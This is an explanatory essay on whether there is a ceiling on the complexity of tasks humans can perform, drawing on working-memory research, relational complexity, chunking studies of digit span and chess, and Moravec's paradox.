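# Is There a Ceiling on the Complexity of Tasks Humans Can Perform?

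## What it would mean for human ability to have a ceiling

Human ability has a ceiling if some tasks are so complex that no person or group could ever perform them, however much time and equipment they had. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, by the economist Korinek (2023), sets out two opposed views. On one view, people's capacity for ever more complex work has no bound. This fits the record since the Industrial Revolution, in which machines took over simple tasks and workers moved on to harder ones. On the other view, the brain is a physical device that processes information, and its finite capacity limits how complex a task it can perform.

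Economists care whether human ability has a ceiling because it could affect wages. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages collapse once machines can do the most complex task that people can do, but may keep rising if there is no such maximum. AI safety researchers care because people may have to judge work they could not have done themselves, a problem known as "scalable oversight". *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, tests this by having weaker judges oversee stronger AI systems.

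A bare yes or no is of little use, because both answers are easy to defend. Nobody can multiply two numbers of a million digits each in their head in a morning, which suggests that there is a ceiling. But given paper, a method and unlimited time, the same person would only need to carry out steps that a schoolchild can manage, which suggests that there isn't one. The two answers differ only in what they assume about tools and time, and most disagreements about human limits seem to involve at least one such unstated assumption.

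### What counts as performing a task

A task is a piece of work with a goal and a standard for success. Wood's influential 1986 paper *Task complexity* breaks every task into products, required acts and information cues. In baking bread, the product is the loaf, the acts include weighing and kneading, and the cues are the recipe and the feel of the dough. In Wood's scheme, a task is more complex when it has more acts and cues, when they depend more on one another, and when those dependencies change during the work.

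Size alone is a poor guide to a task's complexity, though, because anyone can make a huge task by combining small ones. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, requires a task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a large system can be a single long task, because each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

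Whether people "can" perform a task depends on how often they must succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a set of questions meant to be easy for people and awkward for AI. They gave each of their original questions to four people, who worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and without calculators, web search or AI. The researchers kept only the questions that at least three of the four got right. People still answered those questions incorrectly about 9% of the time, and the researchers attributed every wrong answer to human error. So people can do these tasks only if the standard allows some mistakes, such as one in ten.

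A ceiling also depends on whether being able to do a task means succeeding once or succeeding every time. A climber who has got up a cliff on one attempt in twenty can climb it in the first sense but not the second. The right standard depends on the work. A mathematician needs to find a proof only once, while a surgeon needs to succeed with each patient.

A claim about a ceiling should also specify the time, the tools and the person. METR's figures for how long tasks take come mostly from skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. They start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new hire would, and METR expects someone who already knew it to be faster.

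A ceiling is a level of complexity above which people fail to reach a stated success rate, given a stated team size, set of tools and amount of time. A claim that leaves these out is hard to test, because its defender can change them after the fact.

### Four senses of complexity

"Complexity" is the hardest word in the definition to make precise. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, cite a review that found 24 distinct definitions, and they know of no widely accepted formula. Most of the 24 describe only the task. Just two mention what the person already knows, which Chen and colleagues consider a serious gap, since the same material can be complex for a novice and simple for an expert. For example, someone learning English may see "dog" as three separate letters, while a fluent reader sees one word.

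Four senses of "complexity" matter for the question of a ceiling. One is the number of things a person must relate at once. Choosing a restaurant is easy if only the food matters. It gets harder with each added requirement, such as a budget, a friend's diet or everyone's journey home, because a change in one can affect the others. Relating them all uses working memory, the small store that keeps information available while a person thinks. Chen and colleagues contrast learning the symbols of the chemical elements with solving the equation 3x = 9. There are many symbols, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. The equation involves far less material, but a beginner has to take in all the parts of the solution together (15 symbols, on their count) to understand it. They call the equation complex, and the list of symbols difficult but not complex. Other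 writers use "complexity" for anything that makes a task hard, and anyone who uses the word that broadly has to say each time which sense they mean.

Complexity can also mean the number of elementary operations a machine needs to perform a task, which is the measure Korinek and Suh prefer. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computation. Walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a great deal, although people do it while thinking about something else.

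A third measure is how long a skilled person must work to finish a task. Knitting a sweater takes many hours even though no single stitch is difficult. METR rates the difficulty of its tasks this way. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), specifies that the labour is serial, meaning that the hours must be worked one after another.

A final measure is the share of people who succeed. Few people can name a musical note by ear with no other note for comparison, though those who can do it take about a second. The share depends heavily on who attempts the task, since a task that nearly every adult would fail may be routine in one profession.

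Multiplying long numbers shows how much these measures can differ. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results, so two 100-digit numbers require 10,000 small multiplications. This takes a computer a negligible amount of processing. A person working on paper needs a long time, but has few things to relate at once because each step involves only a couple of digits and a carry. Most adults who remember the method could start the calculation.

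Without paper, the same multiplication is one of the rarest feats on record. Zacharias Dase, a nineteenth-century German calculator, multiplied two 100-digit numbers in his head in 8 hours and 45 minutes. Carl Friedrich Gauss remarked that a skilled person with pencil and paper would need about half as long. Dase took 54 seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers. If he used something like the school method, he spent under a second on each small multiplication, compared with more than three seconds in the 100-digit case. The small multiplications were no harder, so the extra time plausibly went on keeping track of a growing number of intermediate results. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* credits Aaryan Shukla with ten such pairs in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds in December 2024, or about 15 seconds a pair, most of which would go on pressing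 the keys if he used a cheap calculator.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are hard for people often seem to be easy for computers, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level at checkers and on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

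Moravec's explanation rests on evolution and on counting operations. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) calls arithmetic an unnatural act for a brain, whose tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. Korinek and Suh similarly estimate that an arithmetic calculation a basic computer does in one operation may take the brain the equivalent of billions. The brain is much better at seeing and moving, which natural selection has shaped for hundreds of millions of years. Moravec estimated that the retina alone makes about 10 million detections of edges and motion per second, and that a computer would need over a billion instructions per second to match it. For decades, the computers available to robot researchers could run only about a million instructions per second. In 1980, a robot cart at Stanford took five hours to find its way across 30 metres.

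In an earlier essay, *The Universal Robot*, Moravec concluded that rational thinking may be less than 100,000 years old and that people are not very good at it in absolute terms. They had no way to notice this because, until recently, they had no competition. If Moravec is right, a task's reputation as profound is weak evidence that it is near any absolute limit of complexity, because it may only be near the limit of a brain that evolved for other work.

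Walking and running, the usual examples of tasks that are hard for machines, are now outdated. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* that six of the 21 robots finished the Beijing race in 2025, and that a robot had beaten the human record within a year. In August 2026, two robots ran 100 metres in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds, both faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. Gil (2026) reports in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* that machines at the same games still had difficulty picking up beans with tweezers and opening a jar. Most of the robot sprinters also ran into the padded wall at the end of the track. In *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, Randolph cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people who see a machine do one thing well wrongly assume it has a human's general competence.

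A version of the mismatch persists in software. Kelly and colleagues asked leading AI models questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries, spread over four close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, at a time when AI systems were contributing to research mathematics.

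The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has ever tested it, which would require a fair sample of all tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. AI researchers talk about the tasks that interest them, which tend to be easy for one and hard for the other. They pass over the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will appear to show an inverse relation whether or not one holds across all tasks. The same objection applies to reading Humanity's First Exam as support for the paradox, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some model had already got wrong.

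Narayanan's objection seems right if the paradox is treated as a law of nature or used to forecast which abilities machines will gain next. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that how hard a task feels to people is an unreliable guide to how much computation it takes, and the question of a ceiling depends only on that claim. His group of tasks that are hard for both people and machines may also include some that are hard for reasons other than complexity. For example, everyone may fail to predict stock prices partly because the necessary information isn't available in advance. Such failures reveal little about complexity, and a ceiling on complexity has to concern tasks where people have what they need and still fail.

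### Three ceilings, and whether they matter

A ceiling on human ability could apply to an unaided person, a person with tools and plenty of time, or an organised group, and there is no reason to expect the same ceiling for all three. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces much of the character of human thought to limits on computation, time and communication, which correspond roughly to these three cases. An unaided person is limited by what one brain can process. Working on paper eases that limit, and then the length of a life becomes the constraint. A group can outlast any of its members, but they have to tell one another what they know, and Korinek points out that speech and the senses carry information slowly.

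No one could do the million-digit multiplication in their head. On paper, the school method needs a trillion small multiplications, which would take one person about 32,000 years at one a second without sleep. Forty thousand clerks working around the clock could do them in less than a year, if somebody could organise the adding up. The task is therefore far above the ceiling for a person working alone, with or without paper, but arguably below the ceiling for a group. It suits groups unusually well because the small multiplications don't depend on one another, whereas much valuable work is harder to divide.

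"Tools" also needs a definition. If a computer does the whole multiplication, the person only presses a key, and any ceiling is the computer's. With pen and paper, the person still does the thinking. Search engines, spreadsheets and AI assistants fall between these cases, so two people who disagree about human limits may only disagree about which tools to allow.

We can therefore establish without an experiment that some limit exists, because a person with a finite brain and a finite life cannot read a text too long for a lifetime. It is much harder to determine whether a limit falls among the tasks that people want done. A limit would matter more if it stopped people from designing some medicines, or from telling whether a powerful machine is safe to switch on, than if it only stopped a clerk working alone from multiplying million-digit numbers.

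Long experience of failure also doesn't show where such a limit lies. People had multiplied long numbers by the slow method since antiquity when, in 1960, Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to do with three multiplications what had always taken four. Repeated at every scale, his method cuts the lone clerk's trillion multiplications to about three billion. At one a second, and ignoring the extra additions, these would take about a century, which is still too long for one life but 300 times shorter than anyone before Karatsuba had reason to expect.

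## How many things a person can relate at once

Someone who adds 79 and 86 in their head first gets 15 from 9 and 6, and then has to hold on to the 5 while adding the tens. They do this with working memory, which is an obvious place to look for a ceiling on what an unaided person can do because every step of a task has to fit inside it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, use a sum like this to separate two demands. The person has to relate the 9 to the 6 to get the 5, and then store the 5 for later, which is the demand psychologists measured first.

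### From seven items to four

The best-known estimate comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People asked to identify a tone from a set conveyed about 2.5 bits of information per judgment, enough to tell five or six tones apart. They could also repeat back about seven items immediately after hearing them. Miller was cautious about whether the similarity between the two results was more than a coincidence. The items people repeated could be digits, letters or words, although a word usually carries far more information than a digit. The limit therefore seemed to be on the number of items, which Miller called chunks, and not on how much information they contained.

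Many psychologists later decided that seven was too high because it includes the help people get from silently repeating and grouping items, as they do with the digits of a phone number. In 1975, Donald Broadbent found that people tend to recall things they know in groups of about three, and suggested that Miller's seven was the combined output of two systems that each hold three or four items. Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments in 2001 and put the typical adult limit at about four chunks, arguing that tests that leave time for rehearsal or grouping inflate the results. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a later summary by Cowan, gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. When people have to keep saying "the" throughout a memory test, which stops them from rehearsing, they remember only about three units, whether these are single words or pairs they have already learned.

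Researchers often get a number like four from a test in which a person glimpses N coloured squares and, after a blank screen, has to say whether a particular square has changed colour. A person who holds k squares in mind knows the answer if the tested square is one of those k, and otherwise guesses. It follows that k = N × (H + C − 1), where H is the share of changes they detect and C is the share of unchanged squares they correctly call unchanged. Someone who sees eight squares and is right 75% of the time for both changed and unchanged squares has a k of 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 4. The formula assumes that people never lose concentration and never group the squares, and neither assumption is quite true.

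Estimates still vary. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) lists results from the squares test that mostly fall between three and four but sometimes exceed five. Researchers who follow the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone get six or seven from other tests. In one of these, people learn a different key press for each of nine features, such as "red" or "square", and then respond to every feature of a figure that combines several. Morra and colleagues compared the two tests. People scored higher on the squares test when they saw the squares for five seconds instead of about an eighth of a second, probably because they had time to group them. The test with figures gave a result one unit higher than the brief squares test. Morra and colleagues think people doing the squares test use one unit of capacity on the procedure itself, which a count of squares doesn't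 include.

Part of the dispute is over what to count. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026) describes a working memory limit of about seven items when a person has nothing else to do, and a rapid fall in that limit as they have to think more at the same time. The lower figures seem more relevant to a ceiling on complexity, since performing a task involves thinking as well as remembering.

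### Relations instead of items

Holding four items in memory is of little use unless a person can relate them. Halford and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, relational complexity, the number of variables a person has to relate in a single mental step.

"Fido is a dog" is a unary relation because it has one variable, filled here by Fido. "A whale is bigger than a dolphin" is a binary relation. Addition is ternary because it relates three numbers, any two of which determine the third. A proportion such as 1/2 = 3/6 is quaternary because it depends on all four numbers, which may be why children find proportions difficult. Halford and colleagues propose that adults can handle about one quaternary relation at a time. They call this a soft limit because most studies find a range of values rather than a sharp cut-off.

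Relating four variables at once is much more demanding than relating two separate pairs. Four variables have six pairwise links, while two separate pairs have only two. If each variable can take ten values, each pair has 100 possible combinations, for a total of 200, while the four variables together have 10,000.

A problem's relational complexity can be lower than its number of parts suggests, because some relations break down into simpler ones. Suppose John plays tennis at the school, and John and Mark both play soccer at the park. Each fact involves a person, a game and a place, but a person can remember who plays which game separately from where each game is played, without relating all three at once. Now suppose Mark also plays soccer at the school. Someone who remembered only who plays which game and where each game is played could wrongly conclude that John plays soccer there too.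 The place now depends on the person and the game together, so the relation has become ternary.

Halford and colleagues give a nine-word sentence that imposes a heavy load: "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. Every word is familiar, but a reader has to fit three people into five roles more or less at once, because they can't work out who did what one verb at a time.

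The limit rises during childhood. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (Hansell, Halford and colleagues, 2015), most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. In one experiment, Glenda Andrews and Halford gave young children clues such as "red above green" and "green above blue". The children found it easier to build a tower from the clues than to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher. A child can build the tower by following one clue at a time, but has to combine both clues to predict the order. When the researchers equalised the number of relations in each decision, predicting was no longer significantly harder than building.

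People also differ in how much they can relate at once. Hansell and colleagues gave 787 twins and siblings, mostly adolescents, three kinds of relational problem. Scores on the three correlated only moderately, at 0.40 to 0.56, so no single test measures this capacity alone. The combined score correlated at 0.65 with IQ, and the researchers attributed 67% of its variation to genetic differences. That percentage applies to differences between people in this sample, not to how far practice or better methods could raise anyone's performance.

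### The experiment with five variables

Relational complexity is difficult to test because people combine familiar items into single units without trying. A baker, for example, treats creaming butter, sugar and egg together as one step. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) avoids this problem by using statistical interactions between fictitious variables. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, so nobody can understand the pattern by looking at one variable at a time.

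Suppose fertiliser makes a plant grow 6 cm taller in sun but only 2 cm taller in shade. Sun therefore adds 4 cm to the benefit of fertiliser. This is a two-way interaction. It takes four bars to show on a graph and is fairly easy to follow.

Suppose those figures are for clay soil, and that in sand fertiliser adds 5 cm in sun and 4 cm in shade. Sun then increases the benefit of fertiliser by 4 cm in clay but only 1 cm in sand, so the interaction is 3 cm stronger in clay. Showing this three-way interaction takes eight bars.

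All of those plants were watered daily. With weekly watering, fertiliser in clay adds 3 cm in sun and 2 cm in shade, while in sand it adds 6 cm in sun and 1 cm in shade. Sun therefore increases the effect of fertiliser by 1 cm in clay and by 5 cm in sand, so clay makes the interaction 4 cm weaker, whereas with daily watering it made the interaction 3 cm stronger. Showing this four-way interaction takes 16 bars, and a fifth variable, such as pot size, would double that to 32.

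The participants in the 2005 experiment were 30 academics experienced in interpreting this kind of data. For each problem, they had to complete a description so that it matched a set of bar graphs. The interactions ranged from two-way to five-way. The researchers timed the answers and asked participants after each problem how confident they were.

Accuracy and confidence fell as the number of variables rose. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a popular account of the study, quotes participants who said "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track" after the harder problems. Halford, Baker and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

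The result is more convincing because the participants were experienced and failed even though they could look at the graphs instead of memorising the bars. The exact number is less certain because it comes from 30 people and one kind of problem. Some of the difficulty may have come from the format, as *Learning to detect patterns in 2 × 2 graphs* (2026) found an advantage for line graphs over bar graphs with only two variables.

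The number also depends on how researchers count. In their 1998 paper, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction between sun, soil and fertiliser would involve four variables, the fourth being the plant's height. The 2005 experiment didn't count the outcome, so four variables meant a four-way interaction. The 1998 paper also reports a survey in which 30 academic staff and graduate students named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. One could defend a limit of three, four or five, depending on how variables are counted and how reliable a person has to be.

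### Why there is a limit

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the limit. If working memory has a fixed number of slots, a person remembers about four items precisely and has to guess about the rest. If people instead spread a shared resource over all the items, there is no maximum number, but each extra item makes memory of the others less precise. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) points out that the two can look alike, because people who remember an item very imprecisely give answers that resemble guesses. Slots would make errors increase fairly abruptly once the limit is passed, while a shared resource would make them increase gradually.

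An older explanation of the limit is that memories fade within seconds unless people rehearse them. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) compared this with two other explanations. One is that memory depends on a limited resource, and they count slot theories as a version of this. The other is that items in memory interfere with one another. They concluded that fading can't explain the limit, at least for verbal material. A limited resource remained possible but was hard to reconcile with several findings. Interference fitted the evidence best, although it had problems too.

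Klaus Oberauer has since argued that the limit is specifically on bindings, temporary links between an item and its position or between one item and another. A waiter who remembers every dish on an order but forgets who ordered which has kept the items but lost the bindings. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) tested this in two experiments with 20 students each. The students saw two, four, six or eight German nouns, one after another, each in its own frame on a screen. A second after the last word, a question mark appeared in one of the frames, and on most trials the students had to choose from a set of options the word that had appeared there. The options could include other words from the list and words that weren't on it.

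Students made more mistakes on longer lists, and almost all of the increase came from choosing a different word from the same list. They chose words from outside the list much less often, even in the experiment that used only 16 words throughout, where those outside words had usually appeared on other recent lists. The students generally knew which words they had just seen but lost track of where each one belonged. One of Oberauer's two statistical models allows for a small decline in memory for the words themselves, so the experiments don't show that people lose only bindings.

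Bindings also affect tasks that hardly seem to involve memory. In *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* (Goecke, Schmitz and Wilhelm, 2021), 115 people took simple speed tests that required two, four or six bindings. They processed information less efficiently when the tests required more bindings, and how well they coped with the extra bindings helped predict their working memory capacity, even after allowing for their general speed.

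If the binding explanation is right, it may account for why the limits on remembering and relating are both near four. To relate several variables, a person has to keep each one linked to its role, and those links are bindings. Halford and colleagues reached a similar idea through simulated neural networks. In their type of model, each additional variable multiplies the number of units needed to represent a relation. If each element takes ten units, a relation between two variables takes about 1,000, one among four takes 100,000, and one among five takes a million. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of the brain, but they suggest why the difficulty might rise so steeply after three or four variables.

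Recent work has added detail without settling the question. *Bindings for Action* (2026) notes that even a computer model that includes interference doesn't yet fully specify how interference limits the number of bindings. *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations* (2025) warns that researchers often confuse the load of relating things with the load of remembering them. A test described in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* (2026) varies the load of relating while always using three numbers. People have to check whether the numbers are all the same, in ascending order or all different. According to Halford's theory, checking that they are all different is hardest because it requires three separate comparisons, and accuracy does fall as the relations become more complex. Since the amount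 of material stays the same, this is evidence that relating things adds difficulty beyond that of remembering them.

### What the limit applies to

The limit of about four applies to the hardest step in a task, when a person uses the easiest method available. It doesn't apply to the task as a whole. Counting the peas in a box may take hundreds of steps, but each is simple.

The plant problem also becomes easy when the bars are labelled with figures and someone has a pencil and a method. They can subtract the bars in pairs, then subtract those differences in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This takes 15 subtractions for the four-way interaction and 31 for a five-way one, and each subtraction relates only three numbers. Halford told the University of Queensland, in *How much information is too much information?* (2005), that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional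 world. That claim goes further than the experiment, and mathematicians work with spaces of many more dimensions by writing equations.

The limit also applies only to unfamiliar material. A driver reads a speed off a dial as one number, without having to relate distance to time. The limit applies to deliberate thought but not to vision, which Halford and colleagues treat as a specialised, high-capacity system that people can't redirect to other problems.

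When a problem exceeds the limit, people may carry on with a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three interacting factors but analysing only two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be correct, but the analysis would miss anything that depended on all three. Halford gave coordinating firefighting as an example of where this could be dangerous, because workers under time pressure may leave out a factor and make the wrong decision. The risk is greatest when circumstances combine in unusual ways, because a simplified picture is then most likely to be wrong.

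The limit could matter most when people are looking for a method. Halford and colleagues argue that people can't break an unfamiliar task into steps without help until they grasp how its parts are related. They cite a puzzle by Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Each step is easy (Friday is three days from now, so tomorrow is Wednesday), but working out which steps to take is a strain. Once one person has found a method, they can teach it to everyone else, but Halford and colleagues think that such teaching is available for only a small part of the thinking people do.

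## How chunking, written notes and splitting into steps extend what one person can do

People fill in tax returns, play chess and design bridges, all of which involve far more than four related things. They do so by learning to treat several items as one, splitting work into smaller steps and writing things down. Each method has drawbacks, and the three together may not be enough for every task.

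### The student who remembered 80 digits

The best-known demonstration of chunking is *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980). With more than 230 hours of practice, one student raised his digit span, the number of digits he could repeat back in order, from 7 to 79. The student, Steve Faloon, co-authored the paper. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Anders Ericsson remembers him as a typical undergraduate.

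Chase and Ericsson (1980) give a fuller account in *Skilled Memory*. A researcher read out random digits at one a second. The next list was one digit longer if Faloon repeated them correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. For four days he mostly rehearsed the digits, and on the fourth he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped because he had started to think of groups of digits as running times. Faloon was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for a mile. Later he used ages and dates for groups that couldn't be times. For example, he remembered 896 as a very old man of 89.6.

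To check that the codes mattered, the researchers gave him lists built to contain no running times. His average span fell by 20%, and on a second measure he dropped almost to his starting level. When they gave him lists made up entirely of running times, his span rose by 27%.

Faloon needed more than codes to recall 80 digits. He could keep only three or four groups in order, which at four digits each is about 16 digits, and his progress stalled soon after that point. He got past it by combining the groups into larger groups, and later combining those into still larger ones, so that he rarely had to keep more than four things in order at any level. He split a list of 80 digits into 22 small groups. Another participant invented equally good codes, based on dates and times of day, but never a fixed structure for organizing them. She got stuck at about 18 digits and eventually gave up.

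Faloon's span for consonants stayed at six or seven, because he could not encode letters as running times. Even with digits, he almost always used groups of three or four. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory was no larger than before, and that he had learned to store digits quickly in long-term memory and retrieve them. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) reviewed this and similar cases and found little evidence that long practice increases the underlying capacity.

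The skill also took time to apply. When the researchers read three digits a second, Faloon's span fell to eight or nine, and he took more than a year and a half to improve on that. *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits* (2009) describes a more extreme case in Chao Lu, who set a world record by memorising 67,890 digits of pi at his own pace but had an ordinary digit span. The 1980 paper's conclusion that practice can improve memory seemingly without limit may well be true of storage, given enough time, but it doesn't cover how many digits Faloon could have related to one another in a single step.

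### Chess positions, real and random

Chess players also build up chunks, but as a by-product of learning the game. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, for five seconds each. From memory, the master then put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase and Simon reasoned that a master who can recall 20 pieces but has room for only about five chunks must be holding four or five pieces in each.

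The result with random positions became a textbook finding, although it came from testing three people and is slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 sets of results and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in all but the 1973 experiment. The advantage is small, though. When two players' ratings differ by 400 points, the stronger should score about ten times as much as the weaker in games between them. The stronger player recalls roughly one more piece from a random position and about five more from a real one.

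This correction supports the idea of chunks. Shuffled pieces form a few familiar patterns by accident, and someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them. If masters instead remembered a position by its overall structure, they should have no advantage when the pieces are shuffled and that structure is gone. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found the same effect beyond chess. Experts did better than novices with random material in 49 of 55 experiments, in fields including music and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for unpublished studies with weaker results.

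Expertise can improve memory outside board games, even for material that is hard to name. In *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* (Corbett, Tangen and colleagues, 2024), 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices studied a print for 30 seconds and then tried to pick out another print of the same finger from a set of ten. The examiners were right 76% of the time and the novices 41%.

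Chunks are specific to what a person has practiced, however. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes a study in which players' skill dropped by about one standard deviation on positions from openings they don't play, enough to bring a grandmaster down to the level of a master. So chunking raises the complexity a person can handle only in areas where they have spent years, and it helps least with problems that are new to everyone.

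Researchers have not settled how experts keep so much information available while they think. In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed the theory of "long-term working memory", in which experts learn to store what they will need in long-term memory, along with cues that let them retrieve it almost at once. Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, compares this with a rival theory by Gobet and Simon, in which a chess master has learned large patterns of perhaps 12 pieces, with slots for the details that vary from game to game. Interrupting chess players does little harm to their memory of a position, but it should do more if they were holding everything in short-term memory. Both theories can explain this result. Delaney considers the theory of long-term working memory too loosely specified to make sharp predictions, and suggests that both theories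 may be needed.

### The price of a chunk

Someone who has stored several things as one can't use the parts straight away. Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, briefly showed people eight coloured patches and then asked which colour had been in a certain place. When the colours always came in the same pairs, people remembered the equivalent of 4.8 colours instead of 3.5, but took about 0.2 seconds longer to answer. In another experiment, almost all the benefit of pairing disappeared when people had to answer within a second. Huang and Awh think that people hold only a label for each pair, as someone might remember "the Belgian flag", and have to look up the colours when they need them.

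It is also unclear how much room a chunk frees for other things. In the computer model in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, storing two similar colours together leaves room for another colour but makes the memory of those two less precise. But *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* reports experiments with familiar word pairs in which chunking seemed to work mainly by helping people rebuild half-forgotten pairs from long-term memory. That would improve recall of the pairs without making room for anything else.

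A chunk leaves out the relations inside it, which is a more serious drawback for the question of whether complexity has a ceiling. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with velocity = distance/time. A driver who reads the speed off a dial as one number can obey a speed limit, but can't work out from that number how much the speed would change if the same journey took half an hour longer. To work that out, the driver has to go back to distance and time, and must again relate three variables.

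People make mistakes when they forget to go back to the parts that a chunk stands for. Suppose someone drives 60 km to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h. Many people would say the average speed is 45 km/h, because they treat the speeds as plain numbers. But the drive takes one hour there and two hours back, so the average is 120 km in three hours, or 40 km/h. The slower speed counts for more because the driver spends longer at it, and the two speeds alone don't show that.

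### Splitting a task into steps

Splitting a task into steps, which psychologists call segmentation, doesn't take years of practice. Suppose one car covers 150 km in two hours and another covers 240 km in three. Which car is faster depends on all four numbers, about as many as an adult can relate at once. But a person can divide 150 by 2 to get 75 and 240 by 3 to get 80, then compare the results. No step involves more than three numbers. Comparing ten cars this way takes more steps, but the steps are no harder.

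Splitting works here because each division turns two numbers into one, and the person only has to compare the results. They have to remember the 75 or write it down while working out the 80. A longer calculation may produce dozens of such intermediate results, too many for anyone to hold in mind without training like Faloon's.

### What notes can and can't replace

Faloon needed more than 200 hours of practice to memorize 80 digits. Anyone with a pencil can write them down in a minute or two, and can record letters just as easily. Notes also last for years and don't interfere with one another. Paper removes the limit on storage almost completely, but a person still has to find the right note at the right moment. Someone with a thick pile of unsorted notes has much the same problem as the participant who coded her digits well but couldn't put them in order.

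People who use notes still have to relate the information in their heads. The academics who failed on five-way interactions had the graphs in front of them throughout, and chess gives similar evidence. In another part of their study, Chase and Simon asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view, so that they had nothing to remember for more than a few seconds. The players still copied a small group of pieces at a time, looking back at the original between groups, because they could take in only a little of the board at once. The master's groups were larger than the other players'.

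Memorising a whole position doesn't help a person relate its pieces to one another either. Delaney describes a woman with no chess experience who learned in 50 hours to memorise chess positions. She could put the pieces back in the right places, but the skill was no use for playing the game.

But a good layout can reduce how much a person has to relate at once. Once the young children in Andrews and Halford's experiment had built their tower, they could look at it to see which block was higher. Similarly, the columns in long multiplication on squared paper show which digits to add. Both arrangements turn a hard act of relating into several easy ones, and the blocks or paper keep the results in place. A calculator goes further and does some of the relating itself.

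### Can every task be split?

Some tasks are much easier to split than others, depending on how many elements a person has to process together because they depend on one another. In cognitive load theory, the approach to learning that Chen, Paas and Sweller use, this number is called "element interactivity". It is low for their list of chemical symbols and high for their equation, at least until practice turns the equation into a single familiar pattern.

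A task with high interactivity can still be split into steps. For example, a staircase light could have 20 switches, each of which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. All 20 switches interact, in the sense that knowing the positions of only 19 gives no information about whether the light is on. But anyone who knows that the light is off when every switch is down can work out whether it is on by checking the switches one at a time and keeping track of whether the number that are up is odd or even.

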